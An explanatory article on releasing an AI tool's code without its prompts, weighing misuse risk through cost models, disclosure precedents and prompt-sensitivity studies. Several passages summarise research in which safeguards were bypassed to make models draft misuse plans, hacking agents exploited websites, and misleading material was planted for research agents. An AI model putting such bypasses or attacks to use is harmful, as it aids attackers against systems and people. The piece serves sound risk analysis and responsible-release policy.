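# Releasing the code of an AI tool without its prompts to limit misuse

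## What an AI tool is made of and which parts can be held back

Many research tools now consist of ordinary software wrapped around a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that writes new text in response to the text it is given, called the prompt. Some of these tools do work that could be useful to criminals as well as researchers, such as probing networks for weaknesses, writing phishing emails for security studies, or planning chemical syntheses. One option for their developers is a code-only release, in which they publish the software but withhold some or all of the prompts. Other researchers can then read and reuse the code, and the developers hope that an attacker who downloads it will lack the instructions that made the tool good at its job. How well this works depends on what the prompts contain and on how much the rest of the tool reveals.

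### The parts of a tool

The model is the part of the tool that reads and writes text. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. Most people who build AI tools do not train their own model. They pay a company for access to one or download one with public weights, so they usually cannot decide whether the weights are withheld.

The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model that calls it, runs other programs, stores results and determines the next step. Programmers also call it a "harness", the term that the Linux Foundation's *What Agentic AI Asks of Open Source Strategy* uses. When a scaffold runs the model in a loop, so that it can take several actions towards a goal, the combination is an agent. An agent needs external tools to act, such as a search engine, a database or a command line.

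The scaffold usually builds a prompt by filling in a prompt template, a reusable text with slots for the user's data. Many tools also send a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before any user input. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, collected 57,640 prompts from the code-sharing site GitHub. Many were written for a common interface that takes a prompt as a series of messages, and 64% of those had exactly two messages, nearly always a system message followed by a user message. Across the whole collection, only 18% of the instructions stated the task. The rest set limits, specified the format or supplied background. Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, describe template writing as dependent on individual expertise and trial and error, so much of a developer's work presumably goes into these supporting instructions.

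The remaining parts are the data the tool works on and the logs, which record what was sent to the model and what came back. A complete log contains every prompt with the template's slots filled in, so a developer who withholds a template but publishes the logs reveals the template anyway.

### A worked example: summarising clinic letters

Take a harmless case, invented but close to real ones. Hospital specialists write to a patient's family doctor after each appointment, and the doctor's practice wants the main points in a table. Someone writes this template and saves it as `letter_summary.txt`:

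```
You summarise letters from hospital clinics for family doctors.
Use only what the letter states. If something is missing,
write "not stated".
Reply with a JSON object and nothing else. Its fields are:
  diagnosis: the main diagnosis, in one short phrase
  medicine_changes: a list of medicines started, stopped or
    changed, with the new dose
  next_step: what the family doctor has to do, and by when

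Clinic: {clinic_name}
Letter: {letter_text}
```

The words in curly brackets are the slots. The scaffold is a few lines of Python:

```python
import json

template = open("letter_summary.txt").read()

def summarise(letter, clinic):
    prompt = template.format(clinic_name=clinic, letter_text=letter)
    reply = call_model(prompt)
    data = json.loads(reply)
    return data["diagnosis"], data["medicine_changes"], data["next_step"]
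```

The function puts the clinic's name and the letter into the slots and sends the result to a model (`call_model` stands for whatever model the practice uses). For a letter about an epilepsy patient, the reply might be:

```json
{"diagnosis": "focal epilepsy",
 "medicine_changes": ["lamotrigine increased to 100 mg twice daily"],
 "next_step": "update the repeat prescription this week"}
```

JSON is a common format for labelled data that other programs can read. The line with `json.loads` is the parser, which turns the reply into labelled values, and the last line picks out the ones for the table. The template includes "nothing else" because the parser stops with an error if the model adds a sentence before the first bracket.

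Published medical tools have a similar structure. *Extracting epilepsy‐related information from unstructured clinic letters using large language models* describes a system that uses different prompts for different categories of information. The prompt templates in *DistillNote* (2025) end with a slot for the patient's admission note and limit the model to one sentence.

If the developer publishes the Python file without `letter_summary.txt`, a stranger who runs the program gets an error at the line that opens the file, before anything reaches a model. The rest of the code is still useful. The call to the model works with any prompt, the parser works on any reply of the right shape, and the code shows that the template takes a clinic name and a letter and asks for a diagnosis, medicine changes and a next step. A competent programmer could write a substitute template in minutes. But the code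 doesn't contain the original's instructions to use only what the letter states and to write "not stated" instead of guessing. A substitute without those instructions would still run, but it might occasionally put an invented dose in the table.

An experiment by Mao and colleagues gives some idea of the size of this gap. They wrote prompt templates in three styles. The first only asked for JSON, the second also named the fields, and the third also explained what belonged in each field. Human raters scored how well the content of GPT-4o's replies matched the intent, and the averages were 3.50, 4.30 and 4.53 out of 5. Someone with the published code could copy the field names from its parser, but the explanations would be in the withheld prompt file. For these tasks, then, the published code would be enough to recover most of the gain. However, the sample was only fifteen filled-in templates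 per style, GPT-4o is now an old model, and extracting fields from a tweet is very different from breaking into a server.

An instruction can also move from the prompt into the code. *Privacy-preserving large language models for structured medical information retrieval* first used the prompt to ask Llama 2, a model from Meta, for JSON, but got defective output that could not be parsed. It then had the software that runs the model enforce the format, so a code-only release would reveal a requirement that it would otherwise have hidden.

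### Why prompts come away easily, and what a developer can release

In the letter program, the template is a separate file that can be deleted in a second. Li, Masri and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories*, examined 92 projects that store prompts as separate files. Among the 20 built around a single application, 80% kept one prompt per file, which makes it easy for a program to load each one. Because the study selected for separate prompt files, the figure doesn't show how common they are. Many developers type prompts directly into their code, but separating them can still be automated. Basmov and colleagues collected all their prompts with a program that finds two common ways of calling a model and traces the text back to where the developer wrote it.

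Some scaffolds are designed for outsiders to supply their own prompts. *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (2024) describes a testing program that loads users' template files and checks that the required slots are present. Withholding the original templates would hardly slow down anyone who had that program and an idea of what to ask.

The choices open to a developer run from publishing everything to publishing nothing:

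| Release | What the public gets | What a stranger could do with the letter program |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Scaffold, templates and any data the developer may lawfully share | Run it as the developer did, given the same model |
| Code without prompts | Scaffold only | Write a new template, then run it |
| Prompts without code | Templates or system prompt | Paste the template and a letter into any chatbot |
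| Reduced version | A smaller or weaker variant | Get poorer summaries |
| Release on request | An offer to send the missing material | Write to the developer and wait |
| Nothing | At most a description | Rebuild it from the description |

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude chat products without the code around them. The programmer Simon Willison, who tracks the changes between versions, describes it as the only major AI lab that publishes such prompts. Academics have long released material on request, and in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) offered the 1,056-token prompt of their hacking agent this way (a token is a word or a piece of one).

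Releases often mix these types. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) presents 1,554 prompts for research on whether models refuse to write malicious software. The release plan is to make the code public and the prompt text gated, so that only approved applicants can get it. These prompts are test questions and do not steer a tool. They also come from benchmarks that other researchers had already released, so the gate adds little protection for any prompts that are still openly available elsewhere.

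Writing on the release of AI models rarely discusses prompts. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) defines four commonly shared components: the model's architecture, its weights, the code that trains it and the code that runs it. The same reasoning applies to prompts. Outsiders can easily write new code to run a model, so withholding that code protects little. Training a leading model cost $10–100 million in 2023, so withholding the weights shut out nearly everyone. Withholding part of a tool protects it only to the extent that outsiders find that part hard to replace, and the hard part of replacing a prompt is finding wording that works.

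### What makes a field sensitive

Nothing in the letter template could hurt anyone, and medical researchers have little reason to hide their own templates. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) prints the full text of a prompt for liver surgery reports. The data in such a tool is the part that needs protecting, because letters and logs describe patients.

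In dual-use fields such as hacking and chemistry, where the same work can serve legitimate or harmful purposes, the worry extends to the instructions. Seger and colleagues put biological and chemical weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure at the top of their list of dangers, and also discuss scams and disinformation.

The danger of a dual-use release depends on its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. *PentestChain* (2026), which describes a tool that coordinates existing security-testing programs, argues that the tool contains no new method of attack and that its added risk is "one of accessibility and scale, not of capability". That is still a risk, because a tool that lets unskilled people do what skilled people already could increases the number of potential attackers.

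### Where the practice comes from

Computer security researchers customarily describe a flaw without releasing a working attack. In a procedure called coordinated disclosure, they tell the affected vendor first and publish after allowing time for a fix. Fang and colleagues point out that many public descriptions also omit step-by-step instructions, so an attacker has to work them out. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026), a paper on the security review of code changes, follows this custom. Maintainers of the affected software receive the mechanism and, where it is safe, a demonstration, while the public version omits the detail needed to reproduce unfixed flaws.

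Developers who withhold the prompts that steer a hacking agent have to decide for themselves when, if ever, secrecy is no longer justified. The reason for keeping a software flaw secret weakens once a fix is released, but prompts have no equivalent fix.

The best-known precedent in AI is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the release an "experiment in responsible disclosure" and pointed to similar debates in biotechnology and cybersecurity. The company published a paper, the code for generating text and a much smaller model with 124 million parameters (roughly, weights). It withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights because it was concerned about fake news, impersonation and spam. It then released larger versions in steps, an approach it called staged release, with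 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion nine months after the announcement.

OpenAI used the time to give four outside organisations research access and to watch public forums for misuse. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) sorted possible misusers into amateurs, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for states. They found some talk of misuse but no significant action. They acknowledged that the best-funded groups are very hard to observe, so the lack of visible action was evidence mainly about the other two.

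Meanwhile, outsiders rebuilt the model. One student in Munich decided not to publish the result, but a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could replicate the work. A staged release can fail even faster if the weights leak. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered access to a hosted version.

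OpenAI had withheld something that took serious computing power to rebuild, which gave it some months. The median prompt in the application projects that Li and colleagues studied is 475 words long. Length is a poor guide to how long a prompt took to write, but trying to recreate one doesn't require a computing cluster.

### Whether a code-only release is open source

A developer who publishes a scaffold may want to call the tool open source. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, issued *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and that they get it in the "preferred form to make modifications". For machine learning this means detailed information about the training data, the complete code used to train and run the system, and the parameters, "such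 as weights or other configuration settings". The word "prompt" does not appear in the definition or in the accompanying answers to common questions.

Without its prompts, the tool as a whole almost certainly fails to meet the definition. On a narrow reading, a prompt is none of the things the definition requires, so a code-only release built around a fully open model could qualify. That reading is hard to defend because the definition covers whole systems as well as models, and it takes the term "preferred form" from the older software definition, where it means the form in which a programmer would modify the program. Anyone who wanted to change what the letter program puts in its summaries would open `letter_summary.txt`. A tool that relies on a commercial model with secret weights fails whether or not its prompts are released. The scaffold alone can still be open source software in the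 older sense, under an approved licence, provided the developer doesn't present it as the complete tool.

Offering the prompts on request would not make the tool open source, since the definition requires that people can use the system "without having to ask for permission". The Open Source Initiative makes an allowance for training data that developers cannot lawfully share, such as medical records, but none for instructions that they consider too dangerous to share. It calls the debate about responsible development "a separate conversation".

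## How holding back prompts is meant to reduce misuse

Developers who withhold prompts expect that anyone who downloads the scaffold for a harmful purpose will have to write replacements, which takes time and some knowledge of both the model and the field. They expect some people to give up and the rest to start later, which would give defenders time to fix flaws, warn likely victims or build ways of detecting the attack.

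Some researchers' release plans follow this reasoning. *FORGE* (2026) describes ways of planting misleading material where AI research agents will find it. The team released a defence and code for measuring the attacks, but kept back the optimised attack material and the software that builds it, aiming to withhold "the components that would most directly lower the cost of real-world misuse". *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tests agents against hostile instructions hidden in what they read. Its release plan is closer to a code-only release. The testing software and some excerpts from the prompts will be public, but only verified researchers will get the runnable prompt files.

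### A simple cost model

Suppose that misusing a tool takes c0 hours of work if its prompts are public and c1 hours if they are not. Each would-be misuser has a budget of b hours that they are willing to spend. With everything public, anyone whose budget is at least c0 goes ahead. Without the prompts, the threshold rises to c1. Withholding therefore stops the people for whom

c0 ≤ b < c1

and nobody else. People with smaller budgets would not have managed anyway, and people with larger ones go ahead after losing c1 − c0 hours. If F(x) is the share of would-be misusers with a budget below x hours, withholding stops a share of F(c1) − F(c0). Making the prompts harder to replace achieves nothing extra unless some people's budgets fall in the added range.

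The table applies this to an imaginary hacking agent, and all its numbers are invented. The costs differ between groups because a skilled person can write replacement prompts faster.

| Group | How many | Budget (hours) | c0 | c1 | Effect of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misusers | 1,000 | 5 | 2 | 40 | Give up |
| Skilled criminals | 50 | 100 | 1 | 15 | Go ahead, 14 hours later |
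| State teams | 3 | 5,000 | 1 | 10 | Go ahead, 9 hours later |
| Students and hobbyists with honest aims | 300 | 10 | 2 | 40 | Give up |
| Professional security teams | 40 | 60 | 1 | 15 | Go ahead, 14 hours later |

Withholding the prompts stops 1,000 of the 1,053 misusers, or 95%, but the share of harm it prevents could be much smaller. Suppose a casual misuser does 1 unit of damage, a criminal 100 and a state team 10,000. Releasing everything would then lead to 36,000 units of damage, and withholding the prompts would prevent 1,000 of them, or under 3%. If the tool let each casual misuser do 10 units, the share prevented would be 22%. Withholding prompts is therefore more useful for a tool that makes novices dangerous than for one that saves experts time.

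Holding back the prompts also turns away 300 students and hobbyists, who have about the same skills as the casual misusers and only a little more patience.

In the model, each person works alone, but only one person has to write good replacement prompts and post them. If finding that post takes an hour, a casual misuser's c1 drops from 40 hours to 3, and withholding the prompts no longer deters any of the 1,000. The post might appear on a criminal forum or come from an honest researcher who wants others to be able to check a result.

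c1 also can't be higher than what it takes to switch to a different tool. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) audited 54 papers on AI agents that break into computer systems. Of these, 21 had published their source code, and another six had printed offensive prompts without releasing the full code. Only four said they were withholding code or restricting access for security reasons. If one developer in this field withholds prompts, a misuser may therefore be able to switch to another tool whose code is public.

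Hours are also a crude measure of what stops people. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Withholding prompts mainly hinders people who lack skill or knowledge. Publishing them wouldn't help someone who can't afford a capable model or has no servers to attack from.

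### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

People between the two thresholds resemble a group that Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, placed in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. People in this group can use published knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after the argument over GPT-2 and asked whether publishing a piece of AI research would cause more misuse than it prevented.

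How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it, so different parts help different people most. A new scientific insight is most useful to capable people who would not quite have thought of it themselves, while code is most useful to less capable people, because experts can rebuild it from the paper. Prompts are probably like code in this respect, since a novice can use them as they are and an expert can write similar ones from a description of the method.

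Publication helps defenders if it tells them something new, if it brings more people to work on a solution, and if an effective solution exists that they can distribute easily. Software flaws often meet these conditions, since a vendor can write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. But when a researcher published a way in 2003 to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be more like the lock case, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone exploited people's trust in a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

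By this reasoning, publishing the prompts of a phishing tool gives defenders little to patch. A system's owner would also learn little about what to fix from the prompts of a hacking agent, even though it attacks software. Happe and Cito found that these agents mostly automate known attacks, and only one of the 54 papers reported a new vulnerability. The prompts would still help researchers reproduce the agent's results, a benefit that Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out because they were weighing only security.

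### Measuring the added risk

The most widely used method for estimating marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists already.
3. Establish what defences exist already.
4. Look for evidence that the release adds to the risk.
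5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They designed it for models with public weights, but a developer can also use it to compare a fully open release with a more restricted one, such as publishing only the code. For a hacking agent, the evidence at step 4 might come from giving one group of novices the code alone and another group the code with its prompts, then comparing how far each gets against a practice network.

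Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. Their own preliminary assessments, from February 2024, rated the marginal risk of open models as low for finding software flaws and considerable for faking sexual images of real people. The rating for software flaws is out of date. Zhang notes that by 2026 Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from public release because of cybersecurity concerns. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison with existing tools, and that a comparison made at release doesn't settle how much harm may follow later. This matters a good deal for a tool with replaceable models, because someone can later run the same scaffold with a newer model.

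Researchers disagree about whether other people's releases should count in assessing a tool's risk. In the marginal-risk framework they do, so a tool that duplicates what attackers already have adds little risk. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that researchers should set aside both the existing literature and the likelihood that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise every developer can truthfully say that one more tool makes hardly any difference, and the field ends up with dozens of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial one.

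A single developer needs to know the marginal effect of withholding prompts, which may be close to zero if two dozen similar tools are already public. Shevlane and Dafoe's question makes more sense for a conference writing rules for all its authors, because it can change what the whole field does.

### The case for withholding

Seger and colleagues wrote that releasing a model has no "undo" function, and a prompt can't be recalled either once strangers have copied it. A developer who withholds a prompt can still publish it later, which is a good reason to wait when the risk is uncertain and likely to become clearer.

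The risk may also grow after release, even if nobody changes the tool. Happe and Cito point out that an offensive agent becomes more dangerous when the models it runs on improve. Only two of the 54 papers they audited acknowledged this. But better models also weaken the case for withholding prompts, because they can help an attacker write the missing ones.

A ready-made tool also attracts people who would never build one. Shevlane and Dafoe call the extreme version the "script kiddie" case, after the slang term for novices who run other people's attack code. Someone might point a finished hacking agent at a former employer on impulse but not spend a weekend writing prompts for it. Even a modest obstacle could stop many of these people, since they will put in so little time and effort, and it also gives them time to think about what they are doing.

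In nine of the 54 papers, the researchers deliberately bypassed the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. When the bypass is in the wording of the prompt, there is a specific reason to withhold it, because publishing the prompt gives the bypass to everyone. Such a prompt is more like a software flaw than most prompts are, because the model's provider can act on it. Coordinated disclosure would be the natural course, but none of the nine papers mentions reporting the bypass to the provider.

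The value of delay depends on what defenders do with the time, and a few weeks does little good if nobody has told them what to prepare for. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a plan to tell the maintainers of affected software about its findings before anything is released. Such advance notice seems to be uncommon. Happe and Cito compared 27 papers that released code or prompts with 27 that did not. Among those that did not, withholding was the only concrete countermeasure they found. When they also counted general security advice, 11 of the releasing papers offered some countermeasure, compared with 7 of the others. These numbers are small, and most of the papers without a release never mentioned availability, so they may have had other reasons for not releasing.

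### Kerckhoffs's principle and the weakness of secrecy

Security specialists have long objected to defences that depend on hiding how something works. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". A cipher that follows Kerckhoffs's principle keeps only the key secret, and the key is short and easy to change.

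Withholding a prompt protects a tool less well than keeping a key secret protects a cipher, though a developer might defend a code-only release by treating the scaffold as the public system and the prompt as its key. A good key is chosen at random from an enormous number of possibilities, the cipher's published design gives no hint of it, and a nearly correct key decrypts nothing. Many different prompts, however, will do the same job, and the scaffold gives clues to what they should contain. An attacker can also start with a mediocre prompt, get mediocre results, and improve on them. Leaks are harder to repair too, because a leaked prompt keeps working with every copy of the scaffold, whereas the owner of a stolen key can replace it and protect all future messages.

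Secrecy also protects less when attackers can practise. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) asked when openness protects a system and when secrecy does. One variable in his model, L, stands for how much an attacker learns from each attack, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004). Secrecy works well for land mines because attackers get few chances to learn where they are. Someone with a scaffold, however, can try fifty prompts against a practice target and read the logs after each one. The company that runs the model is the only outsider likely to notice, and an attacker can avoid that by downloading a model with public weights.

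Other parts of the argument for openness do not carry over to prompts. Kerckhoffs was advising armies on how to protect their own messages. If outsiders find a flaw in a published cipher, its designers can fix it, which makes everyone who uses the cipher safer. Developers withhold a prompt to keep a capability away from strangers, not to protect their own systems. If outsiders study a hacking prompt and improve it, the better prompt is as useful to thieves as it is to companies testing their own networks.

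Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, defend the security community's preference for openness but concede that hiding a system's workings can make it harder to attack. They object to secrecy as the main protection because it breeds false confidence. They also note that security researchers have overwhelmingly supported public work on encrypted messaging and the anonymity network Tor, although criminals use both, because the same functions protect journalists and dissidents. They add that such judgements depend on context. The same reasoning gives some support to public work on an agent that tests networks, but less to work on a tool with few defensive uses.

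Kerckhoffs's principle is still a good test for a developer to apply before a code-only release. The developer assumes that a determined attacker already has the prompts. If publishing the code would then be unacceptable, the code should probably stay private too. If it would be tolerable, withholding the prompts is an extra precaution that may deter some novices, but the safety of the release depends little on keeping them secret.

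### Who can judge the risk before release

The developer usually has to estimate how dangerous the prompts are before anyone outside has used them. Developers know their tool best, but they also want to publish it. In Happe and Cito's audit, 31 of the 54 papers acknowledged that their agent was open to misuse. Only four explicitly weighed the harms against the benefits and stated a decision.

Conferences provide an outside check on what researchers release. For 2026, USENIX Security requires authors to analyse harms and benefits and to list either their mitigations or the remaining risks. It and five other security conferences reserve the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. But authors who post a preprint with their code before submitting the paper have already decided what to release. University ethics boards are mainly concerned with human participants, so an agent that attacks only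 an isolated laboratory network typically needs no review.

Language models are a possible alternative, since they could screen every release cheaply. Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models*, tested how well three of them agreed. They chose 51 papers on language technology with a high potential for misuse. They then bypassed the models' safeguards and had each model draft one plan per paper for misusing that paper's datasets, methods or tools. Each model scored all 153 plans from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, feasibility and technical soundness, and the researchers averaged the three scores.

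| Model acting as judge | Mean overall score, by source of the plans | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.39 to 4.48 | 3.67 and 5.00 |
| Grok-3 | 3.96 to 4.09 | 3.67 and 4.67 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 3.54 to 3.79 | 2.33 and 4.67 |

The judges came closest to agreeing on harmfulness. On feasibility, GPT-4.1 and Grok-3 gave similar scores and Gemini-2.5-pro gave lower ones. Unfortunately, feasibility is what a developer most needs to know. It covered the skill, time, money and computing power that misuse would take, which is roughly c0 in the cost model. Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. For example, one plan did not name its dataset, but GPT-4.1 recorded the name as present, while the other two recorded it as missing.

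A developer could adjust for a judge that was always stricter by the same amount, but it is harder to correct for one that barely distinguishes between plans. GPT-4.1 gave its own 51 plans an average of 4.39 and never less than 4.33, so nearly all of them must have received the same score. Such ratings can't help anyone decide which files to withhold. The researchers had also selected every paper for its potential for misuse, so the experiment did not test whether the models could tell a risky release from a harmless one.

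All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better judges. They scored written plans that nobody carried out, so the scores could not be compared with a true level of danger. Hashemi and colleagues concluded that human evaluation is essential for a credible assessment, but they used no human raters, so experts might have disagreed just as much.

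## What prompts add and how hard they are to replace

In the cost model, withholding prompts deters people only if the extra hours push the job past their budget. The number of extra hours depends on how much worse the tool works with a hastily written prompt and how long it takes to write one as good as the original.

### A hacking agent without its detailed instructions

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested a website-hacking agent without its detailed instructions to measure what they contributed, a method called ablation.

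The agent ran on GPT-4 and could use a web browser, a command line and a Python interpreter. It could also read six documents about web attacks, taken unaltered from the public internet. Its system prompt contained detailed instructions. The team tested the agent on 15 security flaws in isolated websites, and rated four of the flaws as easy, six as medium and five as hard. For each flaw, they set a goal, such as stealing private user data, and gave the agent five attempts of up to ten minutes each. The team counted a flaw as exploited if any attempt worked, because a real attacker needs to succeed only once.

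They then compared the full agent with three reduced versions. All four kept the browser and other tools, because without them the agent couldn't interact with a website.

| Documents | Detailed instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 11 of 15 flaws (73%), including two hard ones |
| Yes | No | No hard flaws and few medium ones |
| No | Yes | No hard flaws and few medium ones, with a larger overall drop |
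| No | No | 13%, close to the much weaker GPT-3.5 at 7% |

The version with documents but no detailed instructions is the most relevant to a code-only release. It still had a basic prompt, so it roughly matches what someone would have after downloading the code and typing in a quick substitute. That person would lose the hard flaws and most of the medium ones, a serious loss. However, nobody in the experiment tried to improve the basic prompt.

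Improving the prompt might not have taken long, because the paper describes what the best one did. It encouraged the model to be creative, try different strategies, follow promising ones through and switch when one failed. The team had seen GPT-4 give up on approaches that were working and get stuck on ones that weren't, and the prompt was meant to correct this. The paper's description gives readers the gist of the withheld text, though the exact wording may have mattered too.

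The documents contributed more than the instructions, and they came from the open web. An outsider would not know which six documents the team picked, but could find others on the same subjects.

These results rest on few cases. Each flaw accounts for nearly seven percentage points, so the difference between removing the documents and removing the instructions could be only one or two flaws. The ablation also tested the agent with only one model, which is now several generations old.

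In a later experiment by Fang and colleagues on publicly disclosed flaws, the agent's success depended heavily on information from outside the prompt. When they kept the prompt but removed the public description of each flaw, the success rate fell from 87% to 7%, or from 13 flaws to one. Without the descriptions, the agent still identified the right flaw in a third of cases but exploited only one of those. A carefully written prompt could not make up for the missing description, which any attacker could have looked up. Testing a hastily written prompt with the description included would have been more relevant to a code-only release, but the experiment did not do this.

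### How much the wording matters

Language models can give quite different results when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing the task, which researchers call prompt sensitivity. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) brings together many such findings, including one by Sclar and colleagues in 2023 that formatting changes alone could cause large differences in performance. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews some of the larger tests that followed. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the prompts changed which models performed best. The same year, Cao and colleagues found a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored only 9% with the worst.

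If an outsider quickly writes a substitute for a withheld prompt, it may therefore perform far worse than the original. But if small changes in wording can lower a score by 45 points, the outsider can also recover those points by trying other wordings, provided they have some way to tell which version works best.

The evidence on whether newer models depend less on wording is mixed. *Beyond Poetry* (2026) had five models write maqamat, a classical Arabic form of ornate prose. Adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score by 0.54, the largest gain of any model, while the newer GPT-5.4-mini scored about the same with every prompt. The researchers took this as a sign that stronger models need less help from the prompt. Examples and structured rules often made the weaker models perform worse.

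Other recent results suggest, by contrast, that a prompt's exact wording can matter a lot. *AfriSyCo* (2026) tests how readily models go along with an assertion in the prompt. In one check with 48 items in Twi, a Ghanaian language, a paraphrase cut the share of cases in which Qwen3-8B chose the endorsed answer from 70.8% to 4.2%. Qwen3-8B is a small model, so this result is weak evidence about the strongest ones.

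*When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models identical data on gene activity and used two similarly worded prompts to ask for a ranked list of 20 genes. For some models the two lists were almost the same, while for others they barely overlapped. Each prompt could still produce very consistent lists when repeated. Someone using a replacement prompt could therefore get consistent, plausible results with no sign that the original prompt would have led to different genes.

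Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, used a program that writes and tests prompts to search for wording that would make GPT-5 mini fail at competition mathematics. Adding trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, cut the model's accuracy from 76% to 10%. Most replies ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. Finding this wording took a deliberate search, so few people would find it by accident, and anyone who did would see the problem after reading a few replies.

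*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) concludes that later models may not need carefully crafted examples but can still be sensitive to phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools. This seems a fair reading of the evidence. If it is right, withholding a prompt that mostly gets a model to do something it already does well will give less protection with each new generation, though a withheld prompt that specifies an unusual procedure may protect the tool for longer.

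A prompt that works well for one model can work badly for another. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents could replicate published AI research. In a second version of the agent, the team changed the prompts to encourage step-by-step work and prevented the agent from stopping early. The score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, but that of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. The team made both changes at once, so the prompts may account for only part of the difference, though the team suspected that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better. A misuser who runs a published scaffold with a different model might have to rewrite the prompts even if the developer had released them. In that case, withholding the prompts hinders the misuser less than it appears to.

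### Formatting instructions and expert knowledge

Some lines in a prompt only tell the model how to format its answer, while others tell it how to do the job well. In the clinic-letter program, "Reply with a JSON object and nothing else" is a formatting instruction, which a programmer could infer from the parser. Suppose an epilepsy nurse noticed that the summaries sometimes confused "increase by 50 mg" with "increase to 50 mg", and added a line telling the model to work out the new total dose. That line contains expert knowledge that a programmer could not infer from the code.

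Agrawal and colleagues' work contains an example of the difference. One of their test systems answers questions that require several documents. It runs a search, reads a summary of the results and then searches again. The starting prompt for writing the second search was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." An outsider could copy all of that from the names in the code. The improved prompt is about a page long. It explains that the second search should look for what the first one missed, and gives examples. In one, the first document contains the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the model should search for the region.

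With GPT-4.1 mini, replacing the bare prompts with improved ones raised the system's score on these questions from 38% to 69%. The difference roughly measures what a code-only release withholds on an ordinary task, because the system got the lower score with little more than the field names.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) tested 132,000 prompt variants to find features that good prompts share. The variants that performed well also gave the most consistent results. Two features explained this: field-specific terms and explicit directions. Novices can write explicit directions but may not know the terms an expert would use without thinking. They can ask a chatbot for the vocabulary of most fields, though, so not knowing it is an obstacle mainly where the terms are obscure or the chatbot refuses to help.

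The same distinction may explain why the documents mattered more than the instructions in the website-hacking experiment. According to the paper, the prompt mostly encouraged persistence, while the documents supplied the knowledge about web attacks. A developer deciding what to withhold should therefore look at where the tool's expertise is stored, which may be in the prompts, reference documents, examples or the code itself.

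### What the published code reveals

The code of the clinic-letter program gives away the template's slots and the fields of the reply. Most published research code comes with more than this. Developers often include tests, short programs that check whether the software still behaves as it should. A test for the letter program might look like this:

```python
def test_missing_next_step():
    letter = "Seen today. Focal epilepsy, well controlled."
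    diagnosis, medicines, next_step = summarise(letter, "Neurology")
    assert next_step == "not stated"
```

The last line checks that the program returns "not stated" when the letter doesn't mention what the family doctor should do next. Nobody could infer this instruction from the code alone, but anyone who reads the test can add it to a new template. A test for the dose problem would have revealed the nurse's line too.

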